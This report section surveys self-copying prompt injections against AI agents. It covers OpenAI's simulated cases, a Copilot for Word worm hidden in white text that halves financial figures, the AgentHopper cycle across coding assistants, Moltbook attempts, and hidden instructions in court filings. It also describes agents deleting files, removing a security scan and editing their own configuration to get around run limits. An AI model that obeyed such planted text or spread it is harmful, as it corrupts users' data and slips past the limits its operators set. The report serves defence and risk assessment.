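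User approval is most useful when requests are rare and clear. For example, a user can make a sensible decision when a customer list is about to go to an unfamiliar website. But users who have to approve every link will probably start approving them without reading. Approval would also be less useful against Morris II, because the data it leaks is hard to tell from details the user meant to send.

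A self-copying prompt can spread when one agent forwards free text to another. Cross recommends checking an agent's output against a fixed structure before another agent receives it. At the firm, the email assistant could send the database agent a form with a customer number, the type of request and a date range. The database agent would never see the original email, and the form would have no place for the attack text. Cross also recommends human approval for bulk messages and for changes that overwrite shared files, but reports no experiment on any of these controls.

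A fixed form should work best against data theft along a pipeline and against CORBA, since both depend on agents reproducing text. It offers little protection against a false bank account number, which fits the account field as well as the right one. An infected email assistant could also fill in a valid form with a harmful request, such as a search for every customer. Paul and Nandy found a similar gap when they restricted each agent to its own tools.

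The form also makes the agents less flexible. A customer might ask for two invoices, mention that one has the wrong address and want the correction sent to an accountant. If the form has no fields for this, the assistant must drop part of the request or hand it to a person. Adding a box for comments would solve this, but the attack could then spread through the box.

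## Have these attacks reached products in use?

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far in purpose-built experiments. A firm deciding how much to spend on defences also needs to know whether such attacks work on software that people use, and whether anyone has tried them on strangers. The evidence falls into four levels of strength.

| Level | What someone has observed | What it leaves open |
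| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | An attack works on a model whose tools, files or colleagues are simulated | Whether a real product's permissions and users would stop it |
| Demonstration on a real product | A researcher makes the attack work in software people use, on accounts and files the researcher controls | How often it works, and whether anyone would use it on others |
| Attempt in the wild | Someone puts the text where strangers' agents will read it | Whether any agent obeyed it and passed it on |
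| Sustained spread in the wild | Strangers' agents infect one another over several hops without further help from the attacker | How much harm it did |

Some studies fall between levels. *AgentWorm* used unmodified OpenClaw software, but on an isolated network. *Invitation Is All You Need!* demonstrated a theft on Google's Gemini assistant but only described the worm that someone could build from it.

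### OpenAI's self-copying injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. Cross dates the discovery to 27 June. According to CBINEWS, it happened while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker. The main examples used three channels.

| Channel | Model under attack | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
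| Email | Research model based on GPT-5.4-mini | Replied in Spanish and quoted the whole message, including the injection |
| Files | Research model based on GPT-5.4-mini | Deleted a folder of reports and copied the attack into a file |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | GPT-5.5 | Sent messages to people the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection |

In the email example, the user only wanted to schedule a training session. The injection made its request look routine by giving an administrative reason for quoting the full message. In another example, an agent removed a security scan from a program's build script after reading an injection that imitated the notes agent software writes when it shortens a long conversation.

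In the Slack attack that CBINEWS describes as "multi-hop", the hops were between messages that a single agent read. Each message seemed relevant to the user's task, but together they led the agent to work on the attacker's task instead. The published examples were all simulated, and no second agent copied the text in any of them, so the finding belongs at the first level.

The Slack case is the most relevant to real products because it used GPT-5.5, a released model that Microsoft adopted for its Word assistant in July. The email and file cases used internal research models.

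### A Word document that infects the next one

The best-documented demonstration on an office product targets that assistant, Copilot for Word. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, describes it in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). An employee asks Copilot to draft a financial report and gives it a market analysis from outside the company as source material. Hidden instructions in the analysis lead Copilot to change figures in the report and to copy the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses the report as a source for another, Copilot does the same to the new report.

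In Måløy's test, the attack halved the financial figures, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. It kept working after the original file was gone because each new document carried a copy of the instructions. These were in white eight-point text on a white page, so a person would not see them, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so Copilot reads the instructions like any other text.

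Brendan Smith writes in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that the hidden prompt in an infected document takes effect only when the file enters Copilot's context. Opening or forwarding the document does not trigger it. The file can enter the context because someone attaches it or because Microsoft's software selects it as relevant to the task, so the employee may never have chosen it.

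Each hop still needs a person to start a new document or edit an old one, so the attack spreads more slowly than one that passes between agents in a chat. The text stops spreading if it is in a memo that nobody reuses, but it could persist for years in quarterly reports if staff base each one on the last. People also have a chance to notice the attack, especially if it halves the same figures in every new report, which would leave an eighth of the original amount after three reports. A smaller change would be harder to spot.

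Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a new editing mode, Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | Måløy finds that the original wording no longer works, but a new text that changes financial figures does |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
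| 15 July | Måløy makes the attack work and copy itself again, using the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes the finding, with the attack still working |

Måløy had planned to wait 90 days before publishing but waited 144. By then, neither a new editing mode nor two newer models had stopped the attack. One success with GPT-5.6 doesn't show how often that model fails, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted most indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests. But an attacker can try many wordings in private and send only one that works.

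According to iTnews, Måløy argues that a model must read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced it. A separate detector would face the same difficulty, because it would have to be about as capable as the model it protects. David C similarly argues that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. Måløy may be too pessimistic about detectors, though. A program could look for white text on a white page without interpreting the text, which would at least force an attacker to find another way to hide it.

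Word's Document Inspector, which looks for hidden content, doesn't catch white text on a white background. Smith suggests working on a copy of the file and either resetting the colour of all the text or exporting it as plain text. Måløy advises customers to treat documents from outside as untrusted and to check anything Copilot has written before reusing it. He disclosed the attack without its exact wording, arguing that organisations can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

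Hidden text itself is an old trick, but Willison (2026) called Måløy's the first he had seen that deliberately copies itself.

### AgentHopper: from one code project to the next

A year earlier, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that an attack could travel between coding assistants through shared code. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes the cycle:

1. A developer's coding agent reads a project that contains the planted text.
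2. The text gets the agent to download and run a program.
3. The program finds other projects on the developer's computer, adds the planted text to them and uploads the changed versions to GitHub.
4. Another developer downloads one of these projects, and that developer's agent reads the text.

The attack worked on GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. The products had different weaknesses, so the text contained separate instructions for each. Rehberger calls this conditional prompt injection, which heise online's *39C3*, a report on his talk at a hacker conference, describes as essentially an if-statement.

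AgentHopper uses a language model only to get in. An ordinary program does the copying, so the text can't change or lose lines the way it does when agents retell it. Papadopoulos and colleagues' altered install script had the same advantage in their imitation of Moltbook.

To contain the experiment, Rehberger made the program ask for approval before it changed any project. The vendors had fixed all the weaknesses by the time he published. In three of the four products, the agent could edit its own configuration to get around the limits on what it could run. A vendor can fix this kind of weakness without teaching the model which instructions to follow.

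Microsoft has a harder problem with Word, because the attack uses Copilot's normal ability to read one document and write another, which requires no special permission. Microsoft did fix an earlier flaw, found by Måløy, that let a web page plant a lasting memory in Copilot. Customers didn't have to do anything to get that fix.

The AgentHopper fixes protect only developers who leave the limits in place. Many agents have a mode that runs every command without asking, and turning it on restores much of the danger. Rehberger therefore also recommends controls on the upload, such as a passphrase on the keys that authorise it and GitHub's rules against overwriting protected versions of a project. These could stop the spread even after an agent has obeyed the malicious text.

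### Attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is a natural place to look for spread in real use because it had tens of thousands of interacting agents at its peak, its posts are public, and many of its agents have files they can edit. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread self-copying ideas on the real site, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

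That wording does not rule out small successes. An attack could have infected a few agents before dying out, and such a small cluster would be hard to tell from ordinary conversation on a large site. An idea that agents retold in their own words would be even harder to trace.

The attempts may have failed for the same reasons as those on the researchers' local copy of the site, where agents distrusted posts and wrote reposts too vague to infect other agents. The same automated selection method had produced texts that spread well in private conversations, so the setting probably explains much of the difference.

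The local copy of Moltbook can't show that the real site is safe. The agents in the copy ran on a few chosen models, and an attacker on the real site could also use a program to spread the attack, as the altered install script did.

### Code repositories

*We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus*, by Mycel Network, is the most specific report of self-copying text in public code. It describes a GitHub project presented as a way for coding agents to coordinate their work. According to Mycel Network, an agent that read the project would embed hidden instructions in all the code it wrote afterwards, and those instructions would affect the next agent to read that code.

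If the account is right, this was an attempted attack in the wild, but the evidence even for an attempt is weak. The account comes from a single blog post, and a badly designed coordination tool could also instruct agents to copy its instructions into their work. The project had ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and one copy made by another user, which suggests that few people had noticed it.

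Conventional malware has got much further by the same route. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a worm that struck on 3 June 2026. One part published 57 malicious packages in more than 286 versions on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Another part went directly into GitHub projects and targeted people who use coding agents.

Unlike AgentHopper and the Word attack, Miasma was a real attack on strangers. But it appears to have spread as ordinary program code, not as text that a model copied. It shows that attackers already see coding agents as a way to break into systems, and that shared code can carry a worm to many victims.

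*The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* predicts that the first worm based on a language model will start in open-source projects, among developers who use agents to write or review code. It also predicts that the worm would be harder to detect because it would vary its methods between attacks, and that it would reach people who have never used an agent. Miasma started where the paper predicted, but it was not driven by a language model.

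### What a table of incidents can't count

Brodt and colleagues' January 2026 table of thirty-six incidents and studies includes spreading as one of its stages. The number of entries that include this stage may not reliably show how often attacks spread.

A count of the table's entries would mostly measure what researchers choose to publish. Morris II is in the table, although its tests involved no real users. Successful attempts to make a worm spread are more likely to be published than failed ones, and repeated uses of a known method attract little attention. Real victims may not know what happened to them, or may prefer not to say. Even if a third of the entries involved spreading, that wouldn't mean a third of attacks on companies do.

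Estimating how often these attacks happen also requires a denominator, such as the number of agents exposed or messages sent. Khodayari and colleagues had one for web pages, but they measured how often people plant prompt injections, which is weak evidence of how often these work or spread. A table of notable cases is better for showing which combinations of stages are possible than for estimating frequency.

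### Blocking and false information

Most demonstrations on real products have involved theft or unwanted actions. Cross mentions a recent one called SalesBleed, in which the security company Zenity Labs found three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce. A poisoned enquiry form could take over an agent and steal customer records without anyone clicking anything. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August 2026, about five weeks before Zenity Labs disclosed them. The attack didn't need to copy itself, because the agent that read the form already had access to the records.

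The Word attack is the clearest case of self-copying false information in a real product. Even if someone finds and deletes the hidden instructions, the halved figures may remain, and a colleague could copy them into the next report. Måløy also found that hidden instructions in an email could make Outlook's Copilot give the wrong calendar times or report a cyberattack that had not happened, although those instructions did not spread.

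People are already trying to plant false or biased information in AI assistants using text that doesn't copy itself. Microsoft reports numerous attempts to get assistants to remember and repeat a recommendation. The attacker creates a link that opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt to save the recommendation to memory. A user who clicks may later get biased advice that looks like the assistant's own judgement. The recommendation doesn't spread beyond that user's assistant unless the assistant repeats it somewhere that others can read.

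Litigants have also put instructions for AI systems in court filings. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Benjamin Smith, 2026) describes a petition in Brazil that contained an instruction for the court's AI system to examine it only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings instructing any AI reader to agree with him. He lost the right to file electronically, although the court said it did not use AI to review filings.

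Smith thinks opposing lawyers are more likely than judges to put such a document through an AI tool. Those lawyers may then use the tool to write a reply, which is the step the Word attack exploits. The Connecticut text was hidden the same way as Måløy's and lacked only the instruction to copy it.

Of the three kinds of attack, blocking has the least evidence of real-world use. The web page Forcepoint found used a false copyright notice to try to make an assistant refuse to answer, but the page did not copy itself. The self-copying attack CORBA has only been used in experiments. Attackers may have little reason to use it, since a stalled group of agents is easy to notice and makes them no money unless someone pays them to stop the attack.

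| Payload | Text that copies itself | Text that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | Simulation: CORBA | Attempt in the wild: the false copyright notice |
| False information | Real product: figures altered in Word | Attempts in the wild: recommendations planted in assistants' memories |
| Data theft | Simulation: Morris II and Prompt Infection | Real product: SalesBleed |
| Goals and unwanted actions | Real products: AgentHopper. Attempts in the wild: Moltbook | Attempts in the wild: instructions hidden in court filings |

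### How would anyone recognise an outbreak?

None of these cases is a confirmed outbreak of text that agents copied from one another. To confirm one, investigators would need to find the same text, or text clearly derived from it, in the files or messages of people with no connection to the attacker. They would also need to show that agents made the copies and that new copies kept appearing after the attacker's original was gone. Måløy's test met the last two conditions, but it used his own documents.

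An outbreak in Word files might go unrecognised for some time. A virus scan would find nothing, because the files contain no malicious program. Each infected report would come from a trusted colleague, and anyone who noticed a wrong figure would probably blame a typing error or an ordinary mistake by the assistant. The documents would sit in private company storage, where outside researchers could not compare them. Moltbook's posts are public, so finding no successful spread there is stronger evidence that none occurred than a lack of reports from offices.
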